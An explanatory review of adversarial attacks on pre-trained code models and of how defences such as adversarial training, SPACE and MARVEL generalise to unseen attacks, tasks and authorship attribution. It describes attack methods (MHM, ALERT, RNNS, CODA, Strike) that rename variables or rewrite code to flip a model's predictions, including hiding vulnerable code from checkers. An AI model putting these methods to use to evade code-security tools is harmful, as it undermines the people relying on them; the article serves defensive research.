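# How well defences for code models generalise to unseen attacks, unseen tasks and authorship attribution

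## What is an attack on a code model, and what counts as unseen?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and classifies it, compares it with other code, summarises it in words or writes more of it. Programmers use such models to look for security flaws, find duplicated code and document functions. Like image classifiers, code models can fail on inputs that an adversary has prepared. An adversary can often turn a model's right answer into a wrong one by changing a program's text without changing what the program does, for instance by renaming a variable. A program altered to mislead a model is called an adversarial example, and the model it misleads is the victim model. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) mentions one possible abuse, in which a malicious programmer tries to hide vulnerable code from an automated checker.

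Researchers have proposed many defences for code models, and they usually test each one on the attacks and tasks they used to build it. Real attackers choose their own methods, so anyone who deploys a defence also needs to know how well it works on attacks and tasks that played no part in its design. It is hard to decide which attacks count as unseen, because two attacks with different names may be almost the same.

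### The models and the tasks

Many of the experiments attack the same few pre-trained models. Engineers first train such a model on a large body of unlabelled code, typically by hiding pieces of a program and having the network fill them in. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of one task. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) sorts the models by architecture. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are encoder-only models, which process a whole program at once and suit classification. GraphCodeBERT also takes in how data flows between variables. CodeGPT is decoder-only, works from left to right and suits text generation. PLBART and CodeT5 combine an encoder with a decoder. All of these models date from 2020 or 2021 and are much smaller than the language models that programmers use in 2026.

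Four tasks come up again and again.

- Clone detection: do two pieces of code do the same thing? The standard data are pairs of Java methods from BigCloneBench. Yang and colleagues cut this down to a balanced set with 90,102 training pairs and 4,000 test pairs, on which CodeBERT is right 96.97% of the time.
- Vulnerability detection: does a function contain a security flaw? Two quite different datasets go by this description. Devign holds functions from the C projects FFmpeg and QEMU, and CodeBERT gets only 63.76% of them right. The OWASP Benchmark is a Java test suite on which Du and colleagues' CodeBERT scores 98.70%.
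- Code summarisation: write a sentence that describes a function. Researchers score the sentence with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with a human-written reference.
- Authorship attribution: who wrote this program? The usual data come from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Yang and colleagues kept 660 Python files by 66 programmers and set aside 132 files for testing.

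### One renamed variable

Yang and colleagues give this example from Devign. The original is on top, and below it is the version that their attack, ALERT, produced:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}

static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

A fine-tuned CodeBERT classified the original correctly but misclassified the renamed version. An older attack, MHM, fooled the same model by renaming the variable to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, a name no programmer would choose here.

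A compiler treats a parameter's name as an arbitrary label, so replacing it consistently leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, provided the new name does not collide with one already in use. If the original program is free of vulnerabilities, so is the renamed version, and the correct answer carries over without anyone rechecking the code. The network, however, receives the text. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) points out that a variable appears in several places, so a single renaming changes the input at all of them while the program still compiles.

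A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit that changes a program's text but not what it does. Renaming is the most common, and others turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop or insert code that has no effect.

The argument that the right answer stays the same is sound for clone and vulnerability detection, where the answer depends on the code's behaviour. It is weaker for summarisation and authorship attribution. Du and colleagues relay the objection that if the new names differ greatly from the old ones, the summary ought to differ too. In authorship attribution, renaming doesn't change who wrote the code, but it removes some of the evidence a perfect judge would use, because the choice of names helps identify the author.

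### Allowed edits and a search

For a model f and an original program x with correct label y, Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models*, define an adversarial example as a program x′ that obeys the rules of the language and gives the same output as x on every legal input, but for which f's prediction differs from y.

Infinitely many programs are equivalent to x, so no attack could try them all. Each attack therefore fixes a set S(x) of programs it may produce from x and a search procedure that picks which of them to try. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) describes earlier attacks in the same way, as transformation rules plus a search through the options the rules allow. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025),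 a review of 45 papers, also classifies the edits separately from the way an attack applies them.

The table sorts six recurring attacks by these two parts. All six are black-box attacks, meaning the attacker can submit programs and see the model's answers and their probabilities, but cannot see inside the network.

| Attack | Allowed edits, S(x) | Search |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | Renaming, with names from a fixed vocabulary | Random proposals, kept or dropped by Metropolis-Hastings sampling |
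| WIR-Random | Renaming, with randomly drawn names | Most influential identifiers first |
| ALERT | Renaming, with names that fit the context | Greedy search, then a genetic algorithm |
| Beam-Attack | Renaming, with names that fit the context | Beam search, one type of statement at a time |
| RNNS | Renaming, with real names of similar meaning and length | Nearest-neighbour search over name representations |
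| CODA | Rewriting loops, branches, arithmetic and constants, then renaming | Moves towards similar programs from a rival class |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced the MHM attack in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*. MHM proposes a new name for a variable and compares the model's probability for the correct label before and after the change. In Pan and colleagues' account, the acceptance ratio is approximately (1 − p′)/(1 − p), where p is the old probability and p′ the new one. Suppose p is 0.9. A name that lowers it to 0.8 gives a ratio of 2, and the attack keeps the name. A name that raises it to 0.95 gives a ratio of one half, and the attack keeps it half the time. Accepting some worse names helps the search escape dead ends but takes more queries. In Du and colleagues' comparison of five attacks, MHM had the highest average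 success rate, 57.83%, and needed about 1,600 queries per program.

WIR-Random, a cruder attack from *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2022), renames each identifier to "UNK", records how much the model's probabilities shift, and ranks the identifiers by that shift. It then replaces them with random names in that order. In the same comparison, it used about 213 queries per program and succeeded 38.77% of the time.

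ALERT also requires new names to look natural. A pre-trained model proposes words that fit the surrounding code, and the attack keeps the 30 candidates whose representations are closest to the original name's. A greedy search starts with the variable whose removal most reduces the attacked model's confidence in the correct answer, gives it the name that lowers that confidence most, and moves on to the next variable. If that fails, the attack uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of renaming plans and keeps those that reduce confidence most.

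Du and colleagues propose Beam-Attack, which also uses names that fit the context. They had noticed that the effect of changing a name depends on where it occurs. For clone detection, changing names inside `for` statements worked best, while for summarisation it was changing the function's own name and parameters. Beam-Attack therefore works through the statement types, starting with those where renaming is most likely to succeed. At each step it keeps the best few partly renamed programs instead of only one, so a bad early choice doesn't necessarily make the attack fail.

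*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNNS, an attack that collects variable names from real public code and uses an encoder, E, to map each name to a vector. If replacing one name with another lowers the victim model's confidence, RNNS continues searching in roughly the same direction by setting the next search point to E(current name) plus a running average of the earlier steps. It fetches the 60 names nearest to that point, tries them on the victim and repeats. Choosing the 60 names requires no queries to the victim. RNNS beat MHM and ALERT on all 18 victim models in the paper's experiments.

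CODA, Tian and colleagues' attack, is the only one of the six that also changes a program's structure. It finds the class that the model ranks second for x and picks training programs from that class that resemble x. It then makes x more like them through edits that don't change what x does. In their example, a sorting function has `for` loops and variables named `a` and `n`. A palindrome checker in the training data has `while` loops and variables named `t` and `len`. After CODA gave the sorting function the checker's loop style and variable names, the model labelled it "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

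Two experiments show that the edits an attack may make and the way it searches for them each affect its success. Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same pool of natural names that ALERT uses. MHM then misled CodeBERT on 35.66% of Devign programs, compared with 53.62% for ALERT, and the difference must come from the search. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RNNS, kept the search fixed but removed their limits on how much a new name may differ from the old one. This raised the success rate against CodeBERT on authorship attribution from 73.39% to 91.74%. An attack may therefore be stronger because it searches better or simply because it has fewer restrictions on names. The published comparison of RNNS with ALERT doesn't separate these two causes, because RNNS also chooses from a far larger set of names.

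### Defences, and how to count

Five families of defence recur.

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the victim model's training data.
- Purification rewrites each incoming program so as to undo an attacker's changes before the victim model receives it.
- Normalisation converts all equivalent versions of a program to one standard form by fixed rules, for example by numbering the variables.
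- Randomised smoothing has the model classify many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer.
- Detection flags suspicious programs so that a person or another tool can deal with them.

Three measures describe how well attacks and defences work. The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs on which the attack misleads the model. The defence success rate is the share of adversarial examples the defended model answers correctly, out of those that fooled the undefended model. Robust accuracy is the share of test programs that the model gets right under every edit the attacker may make (f(x′) = y for all x′ in S(x)).

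Users would want to know a model's robust accuracy, but it usually can't be measured because S(x) is too large to check. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model fails on that program, but if an attack finds none, a better search still might. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Papers also calculate attack success rates differently, which makes the rates harder to compare. Yang and colleagues include only programs that the victim model classifies correctly and that contain at least one local variable. Tian and colleagues include all correctly classified programs and call the result the rate of revealed faults. Summarisation has no right or wrong label, so Du and colleagues call an attack successful when the BLEU score drops to zero.

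A made-up example with 1,000 test programs shows how much this matters. The undefended model gets 800 right. Of those, 750 have a variable to rename, and the attack misleads the model on 300. The attacker stores these 300 adversarial examples. With a defence added, the model answers 270 of the stored examples correctly, but it now makes errors on 30 of the 800 unaltered programs that the undefended model got right. The attacker then runs a fresh search against the defended model and misleads it on 220 of the 770 programs it still gets right.

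| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, over correct programs with a variable to rename | 300 of 750 | 40% |
| Attack success, over all correct programs | 300 of 800 | 37.5% |
| Attack success, over all test programs | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Defence success rate on the stored examples | 270 of 300 | 90% |
| Accuracy under the fresh attack, with defence | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |

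A paper could truthfully report that this defence stops 90% of successful attacks, even though it raises accuracy under attack by only five points.

Real figures shift in the same way. ALERT's 53.62% success rate on Devign counts only the programs that CodeBERT classified correctly before the attack, which were 63.76% of the test set. Over all test programs, the attack succeeds on about 34%, ignoring the few functions without a local variable, and CodeBERT remains correct on roughly 30%.

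The same attack can also have very different success rates in different papers. Four teams ran ALERT against CodeBERT on the same subset of BigCloneBench. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 27.79%, Zhang and colleagues 28.67%, Du and colleagues 14.48%, and Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, 11.07%. Each team fine-tuned its own copy of CodeBERT, which may explain part of the difference. Success rates are therefore much safer to compare within one paper than between papers.

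Small test sets also weaken authorship results. In the RNNS experiments, CodeBERT identified the author of 109 of the 132 test files (82.57%). Each of those 109 files moves the attack success rate by nearly one percentage point, so differences of two or three points mean little.

### What can be new about a test

A held-out attack or task is one that the builders of a defence did not use. It may differ slightly or greatly from the ones they did use.

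The smallest step is a new search over the same edits. A defence that replaced every variable name with a number would be unaffected, because any renaming would produce the same normalised program. A defence that learned from examples has no such guarantee, since different searches tend to explore different regions of S(x). In the RNNS experiments, MHM changed the length of a name by 3.4 to 6.8 characters on average, depending on the victim model, and RNNS by only 2.0 to 2.5. A model trained on MHM's long, odd names might have learned to discount only names like those. Whether adversarial training does better than that has to be tested.

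A new kind of edit is a larger step, because S(x) itself changes and the defence may be unable to undo the edit. *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an attack that inserts an unused text variable containing a line of code from another program. Restoring sensible names leaves that line in place. But not every new edit is dangerous. Du and colleagues combined eight mostly structural edits, such as swapping loop types and adding log statements, and tried up to 500 variants of each program. The average success rate was 12.12%, and on clone detection it stayed below 1%. They suspect that clone detectors see such variations in training, since real clones differ in these ways. CODA's much better results suggest that structural edits do more harm when they are guided and followed by renaming.

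An attack's success rate can differ greatly between datasets for the same task. In vulnerability detection, ALERT misled CodeBERT on 53.62% of Devign programs in Yang and colleagues' tests. In Du and colleagues' tests, the figure was 4.23% on the OWASP Benchmark and 0.14% on Juliet, another security test suite. The most likely reason is that the OWASP programs are easy for CodeBERT to classify, whereas many of its correct answers on Devign are close calls that a small change to the program can reverse. Because ALERT rarely succeeds on OWASP programs even without a defence, a defence's high score against it there is weak evidence of how well that defence would work on Devign.

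How much a new victim model matters depends on the defence. Purification changes only the input, so the same purifier can be tested in front of another model. Adversarial training changes the victim itself, so it has to be repeated for each new victim, and the experiment tests whether the same training method works on another model. Victims also differ in which tasks they are most vulnerable on. On clone detection, the ALERT attack succeeded less often against GraphCodeBERT (7.96%) than against CodeBERT (27.79%), but on Devign it succeeded more often against GraphCodeBERT (76.95%) than against CodeBERT (53.62%).

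A new task is a bigger change than any of these because it alters which features of the program matter to the answer. A purifier can replace a strange variable name with a conventional one without harming vulnerability detection, but in authorship attribution the strange name may be the author's own habit. Attribution is a demanding test because a defence can repair every edit well enough for one task and still damage the evidence for another.

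In authorship attribution, a new set of authors is a large change in itself. A classifier trained on 66 programmers has only 66 possible answers, all of them wrong if a 67th person wrote the program, however well the defence has cleaned up the code. To handle new authors, the system needs a way to answer "none of these" or to compare programs by style without a fixed list of names.

When these changes occur together, the results are hard to interpret. Mu and colleagues built the purifier EP-Shield from the output of MHM, WIR-Random, ALERT and Beam-Attack on clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation. They then tested it against RNNS on vulnerability detection, which changes the search method and the pool of candidate names but keeps the task. They also tested it on authorship attribution, with MHM and ALERT as familiar attacks and RNNS as an unfamiliar one. The attribution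 tests change both the task and the dataset, so we can't tell from a lower score alone which of the two caused the drop. Since RNNS also renames variables, neither experiment includes a new kind of edit.

The most demanding case is an attacker who knows about the defence. In every change described so far, the attacker searches for weaknesses in the undefended model and hopes that they survive the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches against the model and the defence together, and so learns from each query what still gets through. Stored adversarial examples cannot replace that test, because the attacker chose them before the defence existed.

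## Does training against one attack protect against another?

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, names adversarial training as the main defence against semantics-preserving transformations, but warns that the robustness it provides may not extend to new attacks. The experiments mostly support this warning. Training against one attack tends to help against others that make similar edits, but the benefit often shrinks when the edits are of a different kind, and in one large experiment it disappeared.

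### The objective and the shortcut

In its full form, adversarial training is a min-max problem. Let θ stand for the model's weights and L for its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. S(x) is again the set of programs that an attacker may produce from x. The defender wants the weights that solve

```
min over θ of  E [ max over x′ in S(x) of  L(f_θ(x′), y) ]
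```

where E is the average over programs x and their labels y. The inner maximum picks out the equivalent program on which the model does worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights until the model copes even with that one. If the inner maximum for x is small enough, the model answers correctly on everything in S(x). It then makes no difference how an attacker searches, because the set contains nothing to find.

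The inner maximum is the hard part to compute because S(x) is enormous and its members are discrete. No name lies halfway between `buffer` and `queue`, so the defender can't simply follow the gradient to a program with a higher loss. Most teams instead run one attack over the training programs, add the adversarial examples it finds to the training set and fine-tune the model, which takes less computation. Yang and colleagues, for instance, keep at most one adversarial example per program.

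This shortcut replaces the maximum over S(x) with a single point in S(x). Training lowers the loss at that point but doesn't limit it anywhere else. The point was also a weak spot of the old weights, and the new weights may have different ones.

Another problem is that all the stored examples come from one procedure and share its patterns. Suppose an attack always inserts an unused text variable. The model can lower its loss by learning to ignore unused text variables, which is much easier than learning what makes a memory access unsafe. If the model also relies on the order of a function's parameters, nothing in the new training data discourages that.

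In tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the protection from training against one attack carried over to another that searched differently for the same kind of edit, but a noticeable part did not. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on examples from the ALERT attack and tested it on stored examples that had fooled the original model. Accuracy rose by 87.59% on ALERT's examples but by only 67.89% on those from MHM, although they had given MHM the same pool of natural names. For GraphCodeBERT, the gains were about 93% and 75.93%.

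### Eleven edits and six vulnerability detectors

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether protection transfers across a larger difference, from one kind of edit to another. They used six detectors: UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBART, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Their two datasets were the Devign functions, as packaged in the CodeXGLUE benchmark, and VulDeePecker, which contains C and C++ samples whose flaws are mainly buffer and resource-management errors.

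Their eleven transformations cover much more than renaming. Two of them rename things, either the function or its parameters. Two move things around, by reordering the parameters or shifting the function's body into a separate function. Five insert something:

- code that never runs
- a comment
- white space
- a call to a new function that returns nothing
- code from the training set, disguised as a comment

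One removes all comments. The eleventh picks one of the other ten at random for each function.

Their Algorithm 1 makes three comparisons. Each measures the change from an ordinary model's score on the unaltered test set.

1. Train on the original data, and alter the test data with one transformation.
2. Alter the training data and the test data with the same transformation.
3. Alter the training data with one transformation and the test data with another.

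The first two comparisons average over eleven transformations, and the third averages over all 110 ordered pairs of them. The CodeXGLUE results are accuracy scores. For VulDeePecker, where only 28.7% of the samples are vulnerable, Risse and Böhme use F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.

| | UniXcoder, CodeXGLUE | Six-model mean, CodeXGLUE | UniXcoder, VulDeePecker | Six-model mean, VulDeePecker |
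|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on unaltered data | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Only test data altered | −0.043 | −0.025 | −0.028 | −0.043 |
| Training data altered the same way | −0.011 | −0.007 | −0.012 | −0.008 |
| Training data altered another way | −0.050 | −0.032 | −0.054 | −0.059 |

UniXcoder, which led the CodeXGLUE leaderboard at the time, classified 69.3% of the original test functions correctly. Altering the test data lowered this to 65.0%, or about 117 more errors on 2,732 functions. Training on data altered in the same way raised accuracy to 68.2%, recovering 74% of the loss. Averaged over the six detectors, such matching training recovered 69.0% of the loss on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. When the training data was altered in a different way from the test data, UniXcoder's accuracy fell to 64.3%, below the 65.0% it reached with no altered training data.

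The extra harm on CodeXGLUE is small, 0.007 on average or roughly 19 functions, but all six detectors got worse. On VulDeePecker the effect varied by model. Mismatched training barely changed GraphCodeBERT's fall (0.091 instead of 0.093) and slightly reduced VulBERTa's (0.073 instead of 0.082), but it nearly doubled CodeBERT's, from 0.045 to 0.082. On average, training on a different edit restored none of the loss. Whether it makes a detector worse probably depends on the model and the data.

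Some of the 110 "mismatched" pairs combine closely related transformations. For example, inserting a comment and inserting code as a comment count as different transformations, and the random transformation includes all the others. Those pairs should have made transfer look better than it is, yet on average there was none. However, Algorithm 1 replaces the original training set with the altered one, whereas most adversarial training adds altered programs to the originals. A model trained only on functions without comments may do badly on commented code because comments are new to it, which could account for some of the extra fall.

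Risse and Böhme also tried training on a mixture of transformations. They altered each CodeXGLUE training function with a transformation drawn at random from nine of the ten basic ones and tested on the one left out. This restored part of the lost accuracy for all six detectors. It worked better than training on a single different transformation, but worse than training on the one used in the test. However, the left-out transformation was often similar to one of the nine, which is why Risse and Böhme expected an improvement. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well a mixture would protect against an edit unlike any in it.

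Each of the eleven edits was applied mechanically to every function, with no search for the most damaging version. Searching makes a large difference for renaming. Random renaming changed about 1% or less of the detectors' answers, whereas ALERT, which chooses names by querying the model, misled CodeBERT on more than half of the Devign programs that CodeBERT had classified correctly. The most harmful of the eleven edits were reordering parameters, adding a function call and adding training code as a comment. Adding a call changed between 1.8% and 18.1% of predictions, depending on the detector. An attacker could pick the worst edit for each function, so the falls in the table understate the damage an attacker could do.

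The labels are another weak point. Risse and Böhme checked 100 randomly chosen CodeXGLUE functions labelled as vulnerable and found that 68 contained a vulnerability and 23 did not. They couldn't decide on the other 9 within ten minutes each. The absolute accuracies are therefore not very informative. Comparisons between rows of the table are safer because every row uses the same labels, and Risse and Böhme expect these comparisons to hold on clean data. Wrong labels may still make the underlying problem worse, because a model can only fit them by relying on incidental features of the code.

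A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the detectors rely on incidental features. Risse and Böhme paired the vulnerable functions in Devign with their repaired versions and tested whether the detectors could identify the vulnerable ones. After ordinary training, the six detectors averaged 43.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Fine-tuning on such pairs raised the average to 59.8%, but these models scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test set, compared with 65.7% for models with ordinary training. If a detector can't distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version, training it to ignore one irrelevant feature still leaves it relying on the others.

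Altered training data can still improve ordinary vulnerability detection, where vulnerable code is scarce and more of it helps. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied seven natural-looking transformations to Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 real-world samples, and generated over 3.2 million new ones. Accuracy rose by up to 10.1% and F1 by up to 23.6%. These gains don't indicate how the detector would handle an edit outside the seven.

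### Training on one attack's examples, testing on another's

The results are less discouraging with real attacks. Tian and colleagues split each test set in half, then attacked one half to produce extra training data and the other to produce adversarial examples for testing. They used CODA, ALERT and CARROT. CARROT is an older attack that chooses edits using the victim model's gradients, which give the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The figures below are the share of stored adversarial examples that the fine-tuned model answered correctly, averaged over five tasks and three models.

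| Trained on examples from | Tested on CARROT's | Tested on ALERT's | Tested on CODA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56.40% | 51.56% | 49.65% |
| ALERT | 46.57% | 58.94% | 58.15% |
| CODA | 62.19% | 65.67% | 73.95% |

Training on ALERT's examples worked as well against CODA's examples as against ALERT's own, even though ALERT only renames identifiers and CODA also rewrites loops and branches. The likely explanation is that CODA does most of its damage by renaming, which ALERT's examples already cover, so the result need not contradict Risse and Böhme. When Tian and colleagues removed CODA's structural edits, its success rate against CodeBERT fell from 73.04% to 62.73%, whereas removing the renaming instead cut it to 35.14%.

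Some transfers were also poor, which the averages do not show. On authorship attribution, CodeBERT fixed 43.33% of CODA's examples after training on ALERT's, compared with 76.47% after training on CODA's. These percentages are rough because the test half contained only 66 files, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 33-point gap.

*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) compared training on examples from its own attack, GraphCodeAttack, with training on examples from ALERT and CARROT. GraphCodeAttack and ALERT examples improved robustness by about the same amount, and both improved it more than CARROT examples did.

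The most recent comparison is in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its attack, Strike, uses a language model to rewrite small blocks of the program by inserting dead code, replacing control structures or reordering independent statements. Strike tries the rewrites on the victim model, keeps the most damaging and then renames identifiers. The paper compares Strike with CODA and with three renaming attacks, ALERT, Beam-Attack and ITGen. ITGen uses the results of earlier queries to predict which names are worth trying next.

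These are the clone-detection results for CodeGPT and CodeT5. Each cell gives accuracy on the stored examples of the attack named at the top.

| Model and training examples | Strike | CODA | ITGen | Beam-Attack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT, Strike | 89.78% | 93.58% | 95.91% | 91.65% | 91.42% |
| CodeGPT, CODA | 85.08% | 82.54% | 85.90% | 70.33% | 72.68% |
| CodeGPT, ITGen | 71.06% | 72.74% | 69.70% | 70.16% | 78.29% |
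| CodeT5, Strike | 92.24% | 90.85% | 94.20% | 89.13% | 92.57% |
| CodeT5, CODA | 84.95% | 89.79% | 85.63% | 83.71% | 84.65% |
| CodeT5, ITGen | 79.22% | 70.79% | 93.41% | 95.74% | 90.11% |

Training on Strike's examples also protects against every other attack, at about 89% or better. On CodeT5, training on ITGen's examples gives at least 90% against the three renaming attacks but, as one would expect, less against the two that also change structure (79.22% and 70.79%). On CodeGPT, ITGen's examples work poorly even against ITGen itself (69.70%), so there is little protection to transfer.

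Other cells don't follow a simple rule. After training on CODA's examples, which include plenty of renaming, CodeGPT still drops to about 70% on Beam-Attack and 73% on ALERT. After training on Beam-Attack's examples, which contain no structural edits, CodeT5 still scores 88.71% on CODA's. The variety of edits in the training data seems to matter, but it doesn't fully determine how well a model handles another attack.

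Transfer is much weaker on vulnerability detection. The three models correctly classified an average of 68.62% of Strike's stored examples after training on Strike, 55.36% after training on CODA and 50.84% after training on ALERT. Duan and colleagues did not run ITGen on this task. All of these examples had fooled the original model, but the task has only two answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Training on ALERT therefore gave no measurable protection against Strike, and training on CODA gave very little.

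It is also somewhat unclear which dataset Duan and colleagues used. They call it Juliet, but the sizes of its training and test sets and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% exactly match what other papers report for Devign.

The choice of training attack made little difference for code summarisation. Models tested on ALERT's examples had an average BLEU score of 13.64 after training on Strike's examples, 13.56 after training on Beam-Attack's and 12.93 after training on ALERT's own. These models score around 20 on clean code.

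Duan and colleagues built fixed sets of adversarial examples, as Tian and colleagues had, and did not rerun the attacks on the fine-tuned models. They state that their results apply to those sets and not to the whole test distribution. The table therefore shows only whether the fine-tuned models are still fooled by existing adversarial examples.

Neither team reports an obvious control either, which would be a model fine-tuned again without adversarial examples. An adversarial example exploits the quirks of one set of weights, so a second copy of CodeT5 fine-tuned with a different random seed might well get many of the stored examples right. This could explain some of the roughly 70% seen in even the worst rows.

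Defended models can be more vulnerable to new attacks than to older ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran RNNS against three defended models, its success rate exceeded those of older attacks by up to 32.07%.

### Training against the worst case in embedding space

Another approach goes back to the min-max problem and changes the space in which the defender looks for the worst case. Before a network does anything else with a program, it turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Names are separate points, but there are numbers everywhere in between, so the defender can follow the slope of the loss after all. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, built a training method on this idea and called it SPACE. It solves

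```
min over θ of  E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L(f_θ(e(x) + δ), y) ]
```

Here e(x) is the program's embedding, δ is a shift the defender adds to it, and ε limits the size of the shift. For each batch of programs, SPACE starts with δ = 0 and computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves δ a step in that direction and, if δ is now larger than ε, scales it back to size ε. After several steps, it updates the model's weights once, using the gradients from every step.

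Li and colleagues add two rules for programs to the adversarial training on embeddings that researchers already used for natural language. The method shifts only the embeddings of identifiers, because a small change to the embedding of a keyword could amount to a different program with a different correct answer. It also shifts all occurrences of an identifier together, as a consistent renaming would.

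SPACE never trains on actual adversarial programs, so MHM and ALERT are unseen attacks. Li and colleagues ran them against GraphCodeBERT on Devign (which their paper calls Defects4J). The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Training | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Added copies of programs with real edits | 56.24% | 75.91% |
| Worst-case shifts of all tokens | 52.36% | 73.53% |
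| Random shifts of identifiers | 50.27% | 69.54% |
| SPACE | 44.32% | 65.89% |

Adding transformed programs to the training data barely helped, which agrees with Risse and Böhme. SPACE lowered the success rates of both attacks by about 11 percentage points and raised accuracy on unaltered programs from 64.06% to 66.12%. Even random shifts lowered ALERT's success rate to 69.54%, so the two rules alone accounted for more than half of the improvement against ALERT. With SPACE, ALERT still misled the model on about two programs in three.

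Renaming an identifier moves it from one point in the embedding space to another, and SPACE prepares the model only for moves shorter than ε. It isn't designed for a change such as rewriting a loop, which isn't a shift of an identifier. Li and colleagues tested a mixture of three transformations, including renaming, on code search with natural-language queries. The transformations lowered GraphCodeBERT's average score by 6.6 points after ordinary training and by 2.1 after SPACE. However, these were fixed edits, and no attacker chose among them.

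In an independent retest, however, SPACE gave no protection on average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, tested it against ALERT, MHM and CODA on five datasets and three models. The attacks' average success rate rose from 58.90% with ordinary training to 60.23% with SPACE for CodeBERT, from 63.65% to 65.59% for GraphCodeBERT, and from 55.79% to 62.82% for UniXcoder.

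Different attack settings may explain some of the disagreement. MHM misled the undefended GraphCodeBERT on 87.40% of Devign programs in Wang and colleagues' later tests but on only 55.17% in Li and colleagues', so Wang and colleagues seem to have used a much stronger version of the attack. They also had to adapt SPACE to new models and datasets, which they mention as a possible source of error.

Their own defence, MARVEL, trains two copies of a model side by side. One copy receives clean programs. The other receives programs with noise on the embeddings of the identifiers, and MARVEL adjusts the noise to raise the loss, much as SPACE does. Each copy tries to predict the correct labels and also to match the other's probabilities:

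```
loss of noisy copy = (1 − α) × label error + α × KL(clean copy ‖ noisy copy)
```

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The clean copy's loss is the same with the roles swapped, and Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3. They hoped that, by learning from each other, the noisy copy would become more accurate and the clean copy more robust. They then froze both copies, joined their internal representations of each program and trained a final classifier on the result. The noisy copy still receives noise when the model is in use.

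Wang and colleagues attacked the finished models directly, without relying on stored examples. MARVEL had not trained on any of the three attacks, and CODA's structural edits were a new kind of edit for it. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.90% to 30.20% for CodeBERT, from 63.65% to 34.24% for GraphCodeBERT and from 55.79% to 28.55% for UniXcoder. Accuracy on unaltered programs changed by less than 2.5 points on most of the tests and rose by about three on one. MARVEL needs roughly four times the computing time, in training and in use, and twice the memory.

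GraphCodeBERT's results on two of the tasks show how uneven the protection is.

| Task and training | ALERT | MHM | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, ordinary | 80.58% | 87.40% | 98.52% |
| Vulnerability detection, SPACE | 75.96% | 84.34% | 96.54% |
| Vulnerability detection, MARVEL | 49.28% | 68.32% | 87.56% |
| Authorship attribution, ordinary | 61.76% | 75.49% | 92.86% |
| Authorship attribution, SPACE | 76.47% | 83.33% | 90.00% |
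| Authorship attribution, MARVEL | 28.57% | 34.29% | 41.75% |

These are the best results against unseen attacks of any training method here. The improvement is large on authorship attribution, but on vulnerability detection the CODA attack still succeeds nearly nine times in ten.

The noise also makes the gains hard to interpret. ALERT, MHM and CODA all work by comparing the model's probabilities before and after an edit. If MARVEL draws new noise for every query, some of those comparisons will be wrong and the attack will choose worse edits, even if the model is no harder to mislead. An attacker could get around this by submitting each program several times and averaging the probabilities, but none of the three attacks does so.

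In tests on authorship attribution, Wang and colleagues attacked MARVEL's clean copy, which receives no noise in use, by itself. For CodeBERT, the clean copy kept much of the protection. CODA's success rate was 84.91% with ordinary training, 39.25% against the clean copy and 13.08% against the whole of MARVEL. For GraphCodeBERT, the clean copy lost most of the protection. CODA succeeded 80.37% of the time and MHM 68.81%, compared with 92.86% and 75.49% for ordinary training. The two copies also trained differently, so the noise in use may not fully explain the difference between the clean copy and the whole of MARVEL. But at least for GraphCodeBERT, an attack that averages over repeated queries might undo a good part of the improvement.

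## Can a model that repairs suspicious code handle a new attack?

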